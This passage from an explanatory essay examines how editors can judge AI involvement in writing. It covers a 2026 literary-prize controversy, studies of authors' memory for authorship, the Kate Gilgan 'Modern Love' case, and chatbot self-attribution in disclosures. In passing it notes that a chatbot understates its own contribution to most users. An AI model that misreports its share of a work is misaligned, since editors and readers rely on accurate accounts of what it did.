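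Claude's answer then gained authority as other people repeated it. Gibbs and Coto (2026), in *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize*, report that the case went viral after Rausing's statement. Rowe wrote in *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story*, on the website of the British radio station LBC, that Granta had reviewed the story and concluded it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This account left out Claude and the caution at the end of its answer, so a reader would think experienced literary editors had reached the conclusion themselves.

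The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, relied on other evidence, at first the writers' own word. Its director-general, Farook (2026), said on 19 May in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they hadn't used AI. The foundation didn't run the stories through detectors because they were unpublished and it was concerned about consent and ownership.

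A month later, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation had since talked in detail with all the regional winners about how they worked, and had reviewed drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir became the overall winner on 30 June.

This is better evidence than Claude's verdict, because the investigators could ask the writers about particular drafts and check the answers against the dates. But Farook's update didn't include the drafts, and drafts don't always rule out hidden help. The foundation also had a reputation to protect. "Not used to write" may not cover other kinds of help, such as a chatbot's comments on a draft.

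Before the review ended, the dispute had led Granta to announce that it would stop publishing the winners. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), published three weeks before the finding, describes how continued support for Nazir angered Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian novelist who won the regional prize in 2015. After the review, the foundation postponed the opening of the next competition until January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*.

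### The author as a witness

If chatbots' estimates are this unreliable, an editor could ask the author instead. The author knows about other sources of the text, such as other chatbots, conversations with friends and ideas from years ago, which may not appear in a transcript.

An author's denial that AI wrote the text is weak evidence because the author has an interest in the answer. Suppose an honest author always denies it and a dishonest one denies it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 1.25, about the same as for the chatbot that understates its share to most people. If the two statements were independent, together they would raise the probability that the author is honest from 50% to about 62%. They often aren't independent, because the chatbot may have read the author's account before it answered, in which case its agreement adds little or nothing.

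An author who volunteers that a chatbot wrote the ending gives the editor much stronger evidence than one who denies it, because few people confess to using AI when they haven't.

An honest author can also be wrong. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each partner contributed to activities such as cleaning the house. For most activities, the partners' estimates of their own shares added up to more than the whole. This was true even of some unflattering activities, such as causing arguments, so vanity can't fully explain it. Ross and Sicoly thought people remember their own contributions more easily than other people's.

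An author who spent an evening struggling with a paragraph remembers that effort, but may not remember the sentence a chatbot added in a few seconds, even if most of it is still there. An author's honest estimate of "80% mine" can therefore be too high, for the same reason that a spouse's estimate of their own share can be.

People's memory for the source of a text also fades. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, people were worse at identifying the source of ideas and text if they had used AI. They did worst with mixed work, where they had used the chatbot for only the idea or only the writing. Many edited texts are mixed in this way, and disputes about them tend to start much more than a week after they were written.

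In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) compared how much people felt like authors with how much of the chatbot's material they had used. In their experiment, 302 people had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. Before each new request to the chatbot, they rated how confident they were of finishing the task alone. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt like the essay's author and how much they had been in control.

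The researchers removed anything from the chatbot's replies that participants had already written in their messages. They then measured how much of the rest reappeared in the essay, first by matching three-word sequences and then by comparing meaning.

Confidence dropped by at least two points over the session for 83 people and stayed stable for 171. Those who lost confidence had used more of the chatbot's wording and content than the stable group, and they felt less like authors. So people's sense of authorship at least roughly matched how much they had used the chatbot.

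A third group of 33 people lost confidence and then regained it. They felt less like authors than the stable group did, although their essays didn't overlap significantly more with the chatbot's text. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Or asking the chatbot for feedback, which this group did relatively often, may have weakened their feeling of authorship without adding many of the chatbot's words to their essays.

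An editor can't judge from these findings how accurate an author's percentage is. A rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't mean 86% of the words, and Park and colleagues compared whole groups, not each person's rating with that person's text. Their three-word measure is a fraction of the chatbot's text, not of the essay, so it doesn't give the chatbot's share of the essay's words either. If the chatbot wrote 1,500 new words and the author copied 150 of them into a 300-word essay, about 10% of the chatbot's text would reappear, even though the chatbot wrote half the essay.

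### What Kate Gilgan denied

Even an author with a perfect memory can give a misleading answer. In October 2025, the "Modern Love" column in The New York Times published an essay by the Canadian writer Kate Gilgan about losing custody of her young son at the height of her alcoholism. The following March, another writer accused her on social media of having used AI, based only on the essay's style.

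Gilgan answered that "AI wasn't used to generate that content". She told The Atlantic that she had used ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity to conceptualise and edit the piece, but denied pasting any of their output into it. In *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*, Harrison Dupré called the denial "a bit semantic" and concluded that AI had played a prominent part.

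In the interview, Gilgan said she asked the chatbots to gather everything they could find online that would help her get an essay into the column. One told her to focus on a tight story arc, she said, so she rearranged parts of the essay. She also recalled asking them whether passages sounded histrionic and whether she was putting all the blame on her ex-husband. She compared the chatbots to an editor who rephrases a sentence or two and swaps in synonyms but never adds a sentence.

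If that account is complete, the chatbots' word share was small. Their idea share depends on what counts as an idea. The events came from Gilgan's life, and she had already used them in a novel she was writing, but the advice about the story arc came from a chatbot. The causal share is even harder to determine. One observer could credit Gilgan with the restructuring because she asked for feedback and did the rewriting herself, while another could credit the chatbot because she reorganised the essay after it told her what to fix.

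Her denial is reasonable as a statement about who wrote the sentences, but it misled the many readers who wanted to know whether AI had shaped the essay. An editor should expect the same honest author to answer "did you use AI?" and "did AI write this?" differently.

Asking the chatbots wouldn't have settled the matter. Gilgan used whichever one was open on her laptop or phone, so no single conversation contained the whole process. Suppose four chatbots each prompted 10% of the changes to a text. Each could estimate its own share correctly, but an author who showed an editor only one of those estimates would hide the other 30%. One chatbot's estimate of its own share therefore can't settle a dispute about AI in general.

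### Using the estimate to write a disclosure

A defender of self-attribution could accept all this and still find the estimate useful for reminding the author what happened. The author would check the estimate and then make a statement in their own name, so nobody else would have to trust the chatbot.

The defence is convincing when the relevant conversation is still available and the chatbot lists its contributions. An author who reads that the chatbot suggested the opening example can scroll up and check. This compensates for the weakness that Zindulka and colleagues found, because the author no longer has to remember where each part came from. Checking works best right after the text is finished, when the author still remembers what happened outside the chat.

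The disclosure doesn't need a percentage. For the ten-sentence text, the author could write: "I wrote the draft. A chatbot reworded five sentences and added the sixth. I had asked it to fix the clumsy sentences and add an example." An editor who has the drafts can check each statement. Raei's description of what Claude supplied is also more informative than his percentage.

OpenAI recommends that teachers ask students to log their use of ChatGPT and share links to specific conversations. The teacher can then see what the student asked for and what ChatGPT wrote. But a student who had two conversations can share only the harmless one, so the teacher also needs some way of knowing that the record is complete.

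A reminder helps only an author who wants an accurate disclosure. Someone who hopes for a low figure can copy the parts of the answer that suggest the model contributed little and ignore the rest. Even a careful author may be influenced by the first number they see, so it is safer to ask for the list of changes and leave the percentage until the author has reviewed it.

The defence fails if the chatbot has only the finished text. Its list would then be a guess about style, and an author with a hazy memory might accept it as a reminder of things that never happened. The defence also fails when the disclosure is just the chatbot's answer. A reader told that "Claude estimates its contribution at 3%" has to trust Claude, and so again needs a likelihood ratio that nobody has measured. An author who writes "I compared the versions, and about 3% of the words are Claude's" is making their own claim,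 which they can support with the versions and must answer for if it is wrong.
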